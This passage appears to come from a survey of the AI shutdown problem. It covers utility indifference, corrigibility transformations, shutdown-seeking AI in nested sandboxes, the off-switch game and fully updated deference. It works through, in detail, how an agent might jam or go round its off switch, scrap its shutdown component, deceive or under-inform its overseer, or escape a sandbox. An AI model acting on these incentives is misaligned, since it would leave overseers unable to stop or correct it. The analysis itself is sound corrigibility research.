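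Utility indifference meets the first desideratum on the 2015 list, because the agent has an incentive to shut down after someone presses the button. It fails the fourth entirely, since the agent will not give up any utility to keep its subagents obedient. In the coin examples, it violates the second and third, although the agent has no incentive to give up utility to change the odds of a press. It meets the fifth on a suitable interpretation, but this is part of the problem, because an agent that behaves exactly like a maximiser of normal utility until the button is pressed cannot also give up normal utility to stay stoppable.

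Knowing the utility functions doesn't prevent these problems, since the agent in both examples has both functions from the start. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, but they considered the scrapping problem harder because the compensation is central to the method. Causal indifference, a later variant, makes the agent prepare for both cases, but it relies on the agent's model of cause and effect, as do Holtman's designs.

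Carey and Everitt list conditions under which utility indifference works. One is that the agent can still obey a shutdown request after whatever it first does to pursue its normal goal. An entrant who assumes this is assuming that the agent never scraps its shutdown component. Another condition is that the human remains vigilant while the agent pursues its normal goal. Even when all the conditions hold, Carey and Everitt can guarantee only that the agent obeys requests that actually occur.

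Armstrong and O'Rourke show that designers can lose control of an agent by removing its incentive to manipulate an event. In their running example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later earns a reward for serving drinks to people with wristbands, so it gives everyone a wristband. One remedy is to base the reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card. The robot can't influence that, so it no longer gains by giving wristbands to everyone. But the actual wristband no longer affects the reward either. Applied to shutdown, this remedy would produce an agent that responds to what the overseer would have done under some default policy, and the overseer's actual press of the button would have no effect of its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method is unsuitable when people want real control, and they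 offer a more complicated one for those cases.

### Turning a goal into one that accepts updates

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) also starts with a goal that the designers have but may not trust. Hudson defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. He treats shutdown as one kind of goal update. He calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if every update sent through designated channels were guaranteed to leave the agent's goal unchanged.

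His method starts by giving the agent the power to refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to spend resources on jamming a button. The designers then set the reward for each action equal to the long-run reward the action is predicted to bring under the original goal if the agent refused updates. The agent receives this amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting. Finally, the designers set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent cares only about the reward for its current action.

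The delivery robot shows the effect. Suppose it can now refuse a press for free, and the bonus for accepting is 1.

| Plan for the first hour | Expected parcels | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver, refuse a press | 20 | 20 |
| Jam the button, refuse a press | 18 | 18 |
| Jam the button, accept a press | 17 | 19 |
| Deliver, accept a press | 15 | 21 |

The plan that was worst for parcels now earns the most. The robot delivers as usual and stops if somebody presses the button.

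Hudson proves that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any "basic" goal, one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. He also proves that, until the first update request, the new agent achieves the original goal as well as the old one would have. The second result assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. People who know an agent's goal may treat it differently, but Hudson expects them to cooperate more with a corrigible agent. He also shows that the agent lets people interrupt an action partway through. Because the agent receives its reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, it gains nothing by tampering with its goal afterwards.

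The guarantee doesn't stop the agent from disabling its own shutdown when doing so increases its reward. Hudson notes in a footnote that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when blocking them loses it no reward, so the designers must make sure that disruption always loses it at least a little. The scrapping example breaks this condition, because scrapping the shutdown part raises the predicted reward from 10 to 10.1. The bonus for accepting is the same either way, so the transformed agent scraps the part too. This doesn't contradict the theorem. The agent's goal still counts as corrigible because the agent scraps the part to gain 0.1 and would do so even if no update could ever change its goal. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and he suggests pairing his method with incentives for cautious action.

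To handle subagents, Hudson also assumes that the designers know every action that creates an agent without corrigible goals. They penalise those actions by more than the agent could gain from them and let it refuse updates to its subagents as well as to itself, so it never creates an incorrigible agent. Hudson leaves a full definition of this set of actions to later work and suggests that, for now, designers could approximate it as training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But listing every way of creating a dangerous subagent seems no easier than listing every way of blocking a shutdown signal, which Hudson considers impossible and gives elsewhere in the paper as his reason for not penalising bad actions one by one.

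An entrant who uses this method doesn't have to know what the overseer wants. The designers don't need an exact formula for the predictions either, since a second output of the agent's neural network could estimate them. (Hudson also reports experiments in simple grid worlds and with language models.) But the designers do have to build in a reliable way for the agent to refuse shutdown without penalty, and rely on the bonus to stop the agent from using it. If training fails to instil the bonus, the method makes the shutdown problem worse.

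Nayebi considers environments in which an agent can overwrite its own reward with a larger one and earns positive reward in states that people regard as catastrophic. He claims that in these environments, no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five desiderata of 2015. This result covers only discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't rule out Hudson's method, which uses a discount factor of 0. To avoid the problem, Nayebi proposes the five-term utility described in section 1. Its task term can be wrong without making the agent disobedient, though he also proves that an agent can meet the single-round conditions for corrigibility and still leave people worse off on average.

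### Goals that aim at shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. To make it useful, its designers keep it from shutting down until it has done some work. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the AI access in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learns to hack the safe, it will open it and shut itself down, so the goal also works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

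This approach requires the designers to specify only one goal exactly, which is shutdown. The task doesn't appear in the AI's utility function, because it is what the AI must do before users will shut it down, and different users can require different tasks. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as computing use below some threshold, and training the AI by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. They expect this to be considerably easier than training an AI to have the precise balance of two functions that utility indifference requires.

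They also argue that the goal is unlikely to lead to extreme behaviour after the AI has achieved it, because an AI that has shut down can't keep acting. By contrast, an AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made them, so it may keep checking, or keep making more, until it competes with people for resources.

But even one goal is difficult to specify exactly. Goldstein and Robinson worry that an AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disconnect the button so that it can press it without shutting down. The AI might also regard every copy of itself as part of itself and try to destroy them all, along with much else. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) notes that an AI whose goal is to press the button may find a way to press it and stay on, while one whose goal is to be off may blow up the world.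 He suggests combining the two into the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

In Conitzer's proposal, the AI's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is to do an ordinary task. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, with the shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Any worrying ability should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For instance, to guard against an AI that gains free access to the internet, the designers could set up a website that triggers shutdown when the AI visits it. An AI too weak to escape the inner sandbox does best by working on its task.

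Conitzer also sketches a theorem that, under four assumptions, developers never build a dangerous AI. He assumes that for every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level at which an AI can already leave the inner sandbox, that developers will test an AI between those two levels before trying a stronger one, that this AI will immediately leave and press the button, and that the developers will then stop building stronger systems. He acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. Only the third concerns the AI's goal. The second and fourth concern the developers, who may skip levels, or may respond to a button press by strengthening the inner sandbox and carrying on.

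#### Misbehaving in order to be switched off

The main objection to such goals is the danger from section 1 that an agent unable to reach its own button will do harm until somebody presses it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would show a flaw in the AI's environment, which the designers could fix because the AI fails safely. Suppose an AI that should draw cute animals starts to produce disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. They turn it off, adjust the environment and try again. One adjustment is a slow shutdown, in which the designers respond to misbehaviour by cutting the AI's computing power until it is barely running and cannot speed up the process. The AI would then be shut down sooner if it did its task.

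This answer seems adequate for disturbing pictures. It is much weaker for an agent that can threaten serious harm, because the overseer would then want to shut it down at once, which is what the agent wants. Goldstein and Robinson suggest in a footnote that people could let the AI shut down immediately if they noticed it trying to disempower humanity, but an agent that expects this response has a reason to try to disempower humanity. The slow shutdown works only if the overseer will stick to it under threat, and a well-specified goal does nothing to support that assumption.

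Conitzer would design the inner sandbox so that an AI with any skill at manipulation would use that skill to open the sandbox first. The designers might, for example, include puzzles about what other people are thinking and make them easier than manipulating a real person. He concedes that they may misjudge the difficulty. As another fallback, Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only while developing a safe training process, then deploying AIs with ordinary goals. The deployed AIs would have no reason to provoke a shutdown, but they would lack the tripwire and need some other solution to the shutdown problem.

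A further difficulty is that a shutdown-seeking AI might build subagents that don't seek shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson accept this, but they expect the AI to worry about dangerous subagents for the same reasons people do. That seems too hopeful, because people worry about what an AI will do in the years after they build it. An AI that cares only about its own shutdown has a reason to avoid subagents that would keep it running, but no reason to care what they do once it is off. Goldstein and Robinson also say such an AI may not be especially corrigible, since it may resist any attempt to remove its shutdown goal.

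### Who gains and who loses

A prize that lets designers specify the agent's utility function, without assuming that it is correct, would help Nayebi and Hudson most. Both could start from a flawed task goal and focus on making the agent stoppable. Utility indifference would gain little, because it still fails when both of its utility functions are known. Carey and Everitt's constrained algorithm would benefit only if entrants could also take the overseer's true utility function as given, and it would then win in a setting where the overseer hardly needs a shutdown button.

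Letting entries take the utility function as given would put entrants who do without a written function at a disadvantage, because the rules would excuse their competitors from the difficulty of writing one. Thornley's conditions on preferences, for example, don't require a written function, and value learners exist because designers may be unable to write down what people want.

If the rules supplied the agent's utility function, shutdown-seeking entries would lose their main advantage, which is that their designers need to specify only one goal exactly. Their eligibility depends more on whether the problem forbids an agent from trying to cause its own shutdown than on this assumption. Such an agent violates the third desideratum of 2015 and Thornley's second condition, however well its designers have specified its goal. Thorstad's version of the problem has no such ban and would admit it.

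## May an entry assume that the overseer is rational?

A value learner can learn what the overseer wants from a button press only if the overseer presses at sensible times. In this literature, a rational overseer presses the button exactly when stopping the agent is better by the overseer's own utility function.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the standard model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). An agent has a plan that is worth U to the overseer. The overseer knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and can carry out the plan at once (for example by disabling its off switch), announce the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the overseer either switches it off or lets it proceed.

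| The agent's choice | Value if the overseer chooses "off" | Value if the overseer chooses "proceed" |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The agent wants whatever is best for the overseer, so these payoffs apply to both of them.

If the overseer is rational, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. A rational overseer lets the plan proceed if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the agent off, so waiting is worth the larger of U and 0. Acting is worth U and switching off is worth 0, so waiting is worth at least as much as either, whatever U turns out to be, and therefore also on average. If the agent thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average than both alternatives.

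For example, suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the overseer approves the plan if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The agent keeps its off switch because the overseer's decision depends on U. If the switch instead tripped at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to disable the switch and act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike. The agent's uncertainty also matters, because an agent that is sure the plan is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the overseer might block the plan.

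A rational overseer still needs a button to stop plans that only the overseer knows are bad, but no real overseer is perfectly rational.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Acting is still worth 2, so waiting is better only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the plan is good with probability p, where p is above one half, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. The AI therefore defers only when e is at most 1 − p.

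| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Highest error rate the agent tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

An agent that is right with probability p when it acts alone defers only to an overseer who is wrong with probability at most 1 − p. A better-informed agent therefore tolerates less error from the overseer. This is awkward for designers, because a value learner is supposed to become better informed about what the overseer wants, and it becomes less willing to defer as it learns.

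The agent tolerates more error from the overseer when the possible loss is larger. If a plan is good with probability 0.99 but would lose 500 when it is bad, acting has an expected value of 4.9, and the agent tolerates an overseer error rate of up to about 0.34. But this helps only if the agent recognises how bad the plan could be.

Designers might try to preserve deference by keeping the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the agent receives a noisy signal of a customer's preferences. Extra uncertainty made the agent more willing to wait, but past a point it also made the agent less useful. Usefulness fell more steeply when the agent had more actions to choose from.

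#### Which mistakes matter

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" overseer, who lets a plan proceed with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). The number β measures how unreliable the overseer is. At β = 5, for example, the overseer errs about 12 per cent of the time when 10 is at stake and about 45 per cent of the time when only 1 is. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

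σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the probability that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because presses aren't random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were. Waiting is best when the first term is larger.

Under this model, the overseer rarely makes serious mistakes. But a person who misunderstands a complicated plan may make their worst mistakes when the stakes are highest, which is also when a shutdown button matters most.

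Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normal distributions and small mistakes. They allow any belief about U and any pattern of error, and show that the agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the overseer's chance of deciding correctly in each case. It follows from their calculation that acting beats waiting exactly when

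P(good) × P(overseer blocks a good plan) × average gain

is greater than

P(bad) × P(overseer blocks a bad plan) × average loss.

This comparison includes only blocked plans, because waiting makes no difference if the overseer approves. As a result, an agent can defer to an overseer who stops few bad plans and bypass one who would stop them all, so deference may not be a sign of safety. For the plan that is good with probability 0.6, if the overseer approves every good plan but catches only one bad plan in ten, waiting is worth 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. The agent therefore defers, and 90 per cent of the bad plans go ahead with the overseer's approval. If the overseer instead catches every bad plan but also blocks 70 per cent of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so the agent acts without asking.

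Wängberg and colleagues represent an overseer's mistakes as moments when the overseer tries to minimise their own utility. Benavoli and colleagues object that such a person is unrealistic. But with only two options, minimising utility just means picking the worse one, so the calculation covers anyone who sometimes chooses wrongly. Benavoli and colleagues also object, more convincingly, that the agent in this version never learns anything about the overseer's preferences.

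#### Agents that learn from the overseer

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study an agent that does learn. In each round, a human who knows their own preferences orders a robot to take some action, and the robot decides whether to obey. It treats all the orders so far as evidence about the human's preferences, then takes the action that looks best on average. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning that every order is the best one available. (They assume that the robot knows how error-prone the human is and has not ruled out the human's true preferences in advance.)

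If the human is less than rational, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it gains more from disobeying the worse the orders are. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot that learned by a simpler method became less obedient over time, until it followed only the optimal orders. Such an agent would eventually obey a shutdown command only when it would have chosen to stop anyway.

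*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) covers agents that use machine learning to estimate a human's utilities from the preferences the human communicates. In its analysis, such an agent never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is rational only within limits, the agent's uncertainty about the human's utilities is necessary, but not sufficient, to ensure that it leaves the switch alone. Benavoli and colleagues add that people can look irrational when they aren't. If designers make someone choose between two options they cannot rank, that person may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the agent will treat this as error.

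#### What the agent has to believe

The agent in these models acts on its beliefs about the overseer, so it may not defer even if the overseer is rational. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not defer because it does not value learning, or because it values learning but is not certain to learn our actual preferences.

Each reason concerns a different part of the proof. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a standard result that free information never lowers expected value. That comparison does not apply to an agent that does not value learning, however good the overseer is. An agent that doubts whether a press reflects what people really want is in much the same position as one that thinks e is above zero, even if the overseer never errs.

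The agent must also lose little or nothing by asking. In the original example, a perfect overseer makes waiting worth 4 more than acting, so the agent would stop asking if the delay reduced its payoff by more than 4.

### An overseer who knows less than the agent

A perfectly rational overseer can still lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) keep a rational human and an agent with exactly the human's goals, but let each see something the other doesn't.

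In the main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only the user knows. The agent has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

| | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
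| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees. The expected value is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair can do better if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Being asked then lets the user infer that the agent has the newer code. A user with version 1.0 still refuses and a user with version 2.0 still agrees, but the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement. Under it, the agent sometimes runs code that the user would have blocked if asked.

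It is optimal for the agent always to defer to the human if the agent's observations are redundant, meaning that they carry no information about the situation beyond what the human's observations already contain. The original game meets this condition because the human there knows everything relevant. If the human's observations are redundant instead, it is optimal for the agent never to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can backfire. Consider a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent always asks before running code. If the user sees the whole number, the agent runs one of the two types of code without asking. The expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the user gets fewer chances to say no.

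If the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again, and the expected value in the file example would rise to 2. But when communication is limited, allowing more of it can make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an agent that always waits would almost never wait if it were allowed one more message.

In these examples the agent bypasses the user for the user's benefit, so it might qualify for a prize that rewarded only good outcomes, but it would fail under either Thornley's conditions or the 2015 desiderata. An entrant who relies on the off-switch theorem must therefore assume that the overseer is well informed as well as rational. That assumption looks weakest for very capable agents, which may have more sensors and think faster than their overseers.

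### Vigilance instead of rationality

Carey and Everitt replace rationality with vigilance, which section 1 described in words. Formally, let I be the information the human has when deciding whether to ask for shutdown. The human is vigilant if

E[U | I] < E[U if the agent shuts down | I] implies that the human asks for shutdown.

Both expectations depend on what the agent will actually do, including after the human decides.

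A vigilant overseer doesn't need to know U. Suppose an overseer knows only that the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Letting it proceed is worth 2 on average, so the overseer can stay silent and still be vigilant, even though four in ten such plans do harm. A vigilant overseer can also request shutdown unnecessarily, so an overseer who always requests it is vigilant.

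Vigilance is therefore a poor replacement for rationality in the off-switch game. The overseer who blocks every bad plan and 70 per cent of the good ones is vigilant, yet the agent in that example acts without asking. Carey and Everitt's conditions for a value learner to shut down whenever it should include that the human never asks for shutdown when the agent would do better to continue. If a prize let entrants assume only vigilance, those proposing value learners could not assume a condition they need.

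Vigilance is more useful for designs that obey requests regardless of their merit, but Carey and Everitt require it with probability one, which is still demanding. They suggest aids such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, agents that explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lying from an agent's internal workings. They expect some existing methods to fall short of certainty. An entrant could reasonably assume a weaker version, in which the overseer misses a necessary shutdown with some small stated probability, and show how the expected harm grows with that probability.

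Another approach assumes less about the overseer's skill and more about how the agent's and the overseer's incentives fit together. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds. In each round, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. In one simulation, the human knew nothing about the task and intervened by picking at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent learned to ask near danger, the human learned to oversee there, and the pair completed the task without a safety violation.

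Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting more independently, the human does not lose. They assume that asking lowers the agent's payoff and that the game has a "potential", a single quantity that changes by the same amount as either player's payoff when that player alone changes strategy. They treat these conditions as requirements for designers to meet. For a shutdown prize, this moves the difficulty from the overseer to the agent's goal, since an agent with a badly wrong goal may not share any such quantity with its overseer. The human in this model also cannot stop an agent that chooses to act without asking.

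### What obedience costs

For many designs, including utility indifference and the proposals of Nayebi and of Benavoli and colleagues, the proof that the agent obeys doesn't need to assume that the overseer is rational. But the results of obedience still depend on the overseer.

Suppose an agent always announces the plan from the first example and does as the overseer decides. If the overseer's error rate is 0.2, the expected value is 4, twice that of acting alone. At 0.5 it is 1, less than acting alone, and at 0.7 it is −1, worse than having no agent. Milli and colleagues call the difference between a learning robot's results and an obedient robot's results the "autonomy advantage", which designers give up if they insist on obedience.

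An irrational overseer is less of a problem if the agent only has to obey shutdown requests. An obedient agent does worse than one that ignores its shutdown button only when the overseer stops something worth continuing. If the overseer fails to press the button, both agents carry on and do the same damage. The harm from obedience is then mostly lost work, provided that stopping is safe. Carey and Everitt mention a system that runs an electricity network, where an abrupt stop could be dangerous.

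Two examples in this literature make disobedience look attractive, but neither shows that a self-driving car should judge whether its overseer is competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. Both are right about the child, but the manufacturer could give the button to a parent instead. A car that ignores people it considers incompetent may also misjudge and ignore a competent adult who has noticed a fault in the car.

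Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey. But they think a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong, so for now they want robots to err on the side of obedience. They suggest that a robot act on whichever preferences best explain the orders it has received. If there is a limit on how extreme those preferences can be, such a robot always obeys a person's first order whenever some preferences it considers possible would make that order the best one. The guarantee doesn't cover later orders, so this only delays the problem.

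An overseer may also be malicious. Carey and Everitt accept that designers may have to limit users' control when users make harmful requests. A shutdown prize can mostly ignore this possibility, since a malicious person can do less harm by stopping an agent than by directing it. The exception is an agent that people depend on, where the choice of who controls the shutdown button matters more than the agent's reasoning.

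### Can an entry assume that the agent won't manipulate the overseer?

In the off-switch game, the agent can disable the switch but cannot change the overseer's mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their simple model represents more complex situations that may include deception and physical coercion, and they expect its main lesson to apply to those situations too. The error-rate calculation has a similar limitation because it treats the error rate e as a property of the overseer that the agent cannot change.

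Suppose the agent can also announce its plan in a misleading way that guarantees approval. If misleading the overseer carries no penalty, this option is worth as much as acting at once, which is 2 in the example. Honest waiting is worth 6 − 10e. The agent therefore prefers deception to honest waiting when e is above 0.4, which is also when it would have preferred to disable the switch. If an entry removes the option of disabling the switch but leaves the agent free to choose its words, in those cases the agent will resist by deceiving the overseer instead.

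Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a goal of human welfare rules out destroying the people it concerns but does not by itself rule out influencing those who can stop the agent. In Garber and colleagues' model, when the human ignores what the agent's behaviour reveals, giving them more information can lower the payoff they share with the agent. An agent that wants only what is best for such a person could therefore have a reason to keep them less informed.

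Removing the agent's incentive to influence whether the overseer presses the shutdown button doesn't make the overseer competent. Carey and Everitt point out that causal indifference gives an agent no reason to influence the shutdown instruction, but also no reason to inform the human properly. An overseer may then fail to press the button because nobody told them about the danger.

Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure vigilance. This rules out lies and threats that would prevent a necessary request, but it still permits the manipulation described in section 1.

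An entry that simply assumes the agent never manipulates its overseer would leave a large part of the shutdown problem unsolved, because talking the overseer out of pressing the button is one way to prevent a shutdown. An assumption about the overseer alone is easier to defend. For example, an entrant might assume that the overseer misses at most one necessary shutdown in a hundred when accurately informed and under no pressure. The entrant would then have to prove that the agent keeps the overseer accurately informed and doesn't pressure them.

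## May an entry assume that the agent starts with the right beliefs about human goals?

A value learner doesn't know the overseer's utility function. In the usual model, its designers give it a formula for that function with an unknown parameter, θ, and a prior over the values θ might take. The agent then narrows down θ by watching the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume correct starting beliefs in the off-switch game, where the agent's initial belief about its plan's value is the same distribution from which the model draws that value.

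An entrant who assumes correct starting beliefs assumes that both the formula and the prior over θ are right. Evidence can correct a poor prior, unless the prior gives the true value of θ zero probability, but it can't correct the formula, because the agent uses the formula to interpret the evidence.

### A mistake that evidence cannot correct

In Carey's game from section 2, the safe action is worth 1 and the risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, but one agent in ten uses 2 + 52θ by mistake. Both kinds of agent have the correct prior, that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both also assume that the human recommends the best action, except less than 1 per cent of the time, when the recommendation is random.

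The working agent behaves as a value learner should. Without advice, it expects the risky action to be worth −24 on average, so it takes the safe one. If the human recommends the risky action, the agent concludes that θ is almost certainly 0 and follows the advice. An honest human therefore gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, or 1.5 on average.

The faulty agent believes the risky action is best whether θ is 0 or 1, so it expects the human to recommend that action in either case. If the human recommends the safe action instead, the agent can only explain this as a slip, which is no evidence about θ. It still values the risky action at 28, the average of 2 and 54, and would do so even after a hundred such warnings.

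| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does if θ is 1 | Best expected value for the human |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky action | −1.05 |
| A button the agent may ignore | Ignores it | −1.05 |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 1.45 |
| Hard-coded shutdown with a way round it | Goes round it | Negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown and a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | 0 |

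The first value is 0.9 × 1.5 for the working agent plus 0.1 × (−24) for the faulty one, or −1.05. In the hard-coded version, the human can raise the value from the 0.9 in section 2 to 1.45 by recommending the risky action when θ is 0 and ordering a shutdown only when θ is 1. Hard-coding the shutdown is therefore worth 2.5 to the human, which equals the expected loss from a 5 per cent chance of losing 50.

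The faulty agent goes round the button because it knows that people sometimes make random choices. By its own formula nobody has a good reason to stop it, so it expects a shutdown order only by accident, with a probability below 1 per cent. That small risk is enough to justify a detour that loses it nothing. The large reward removes the incentive for the detour, but the working agent then shuts down too, and the human gets nothing from either agent.

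Carey says that an erroneous prior can cause the same problems in trivially modified versions of the games. For example, an agent that has the correct formula but assigns zero probability to θ = 1 will value the risky action at 2, whatever the human says. The theorems about value learners require the agent's updated beliefs about θ to be correct, so they don't cover such agents.

### How much doubt would be enough?

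The faulty agent is dangerous because it assigns the correct formula zero probability. Suppose it assigned 1 per cent to the correct formula and 99 per cent to its own, and that the human recommends the wrong action one time in 200. After one warning, the agent thinks it equally likely that the human made a mistake and that the risky action would lose 50. Its estimate of the risky action's value falls from about 28 to about −11, so it avoids that action. If it assigned the correct formula only 0.1 per cent, one warning would leave the estimate at about 21, but a second independent warning would lower it to about −46.

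So a designer who cannot find the right formula might still make the agent responsive by including many formulas. Milli and colleagues found support for this in simulations where they gave robots a wrong list of the features that matter to a human. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still achieved more than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots that lacked a relevant feature obeyed less than they should have, and some would have done better by obeying every order.

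Milli and colleagues also use disobedience as a warning sign. The robot from section 4 should nearly always obey a first order, so if it is about to refuse one, it can infer that its model is missing something and become more obedient. The same check would detect Carey's sign error, because the faulty agent refuses the first warning it receives. It would not detect the error in section 2, where the agent confuses a better action with a worse one, because that agent believes it is obeying.

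The 1 per cent example is also easy because it has only two formulas, and one of them is right. A real designer would have to include the right formula, or one close to it, among the possibilities without knowing which formula is right.

### The problem of fully updated deference

A broad prior gives the agent a reason to listen to the overseer, but the agent may want to listen without letting the overseer stop it. *Fully updated deference* makes this objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, defends.

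Suppose an agent thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that the overseer knows which. It starts to pursue the first, and the overseer reaches for the shutdown button. The agent concludes that the first function is wrong and considers the other two equally likely. Pursuing the correct function would score 100, and pursuing a wrong one would score 0. If the agent shut down, the overseer would score 60 working alone.

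| The agent's option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the first function | 0 |
| Pick one of the other two | 50 |
| Divide its effort between them | 50 |
| Let the overseer shut it down | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is correct, then pursue it | 100, minus the cost of doing so |

If the agent has only the first four options, it accepts shutdown even though it is far more capable than the overseer. If it also has the fifth, it resists whenever the combined loss from resisting and learning is less than 40. Once the agent has learned everything it expects to learn from the overseer, it gains nothing more by deferring. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

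Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, the overseer's decision is the agent's only source of information about its objective. They note that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example from section 4, waiting for an overseer who errs 20 per cent of the time is worth 4. An agent that could find out for itself whether the plan is good would expect a payoff of 6, so it would give up as much as 2 to disable the switch and investigate.

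An agent whose starting beliefs are right may end up resisting shutdown in order to do what the overseer wants, but the same behaviour can be disastrous if the formula is wrong. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. The colour corresponds to θ, and the paperclips are the mistake in the formula. People tell the AI that if it lets them shut it down, they will at least fill the universe with plenty of the right colour. The AI asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, and no longer needs them.

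#### Attempts to keep the agent uncertain

The agent in the example accepts shutdown only because it thinks the overseer's behaviour depends on which utility function is correct. If that is true, the agent can learn which function is correct by watching the overseer, even though a designer might try to make it believe that it can't.

The overseer's behaviour might be ambiguous, so that it suits all the remaining functions fairly well. The agent could then probably find something that suits all of them even better, and it would prefer to do that. If the agent's uncertainty has no connection with human behaviour, the agent has no reason to defer. Once it has gathered all the evidence it can, it will maximise the average of the remaining functions, much as if its designers had given it that average as a fixed goal.

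The same problem applies to the agent's prior, meaning its starting beliefs. An agent that expects its current prior to lead it to a certain goal has a reason to stop people from replacing that prior with one that leads to a different goal. So the overseer may be unable to fix a mistaken prior by editing it.

*Fully updated deference* leaves open one line of research, which is to design an agent that expects its conclusions about the correct utility function to be wrong however it reaches them, and expects humans to do better. The agent would treat an attempt to shut it down as evidence of this. It is hard to explain why the agent wouldn't use that evidence to revise its conclusions and then trust the revised version.

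### The reply from assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which an AI tries to maximise a human's utility but only the human knows what that utility is. The off-switch game is a simple example. Stuart Russell, who co-authored it and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, replied to the objection in exchanges that the blog post reproduces.

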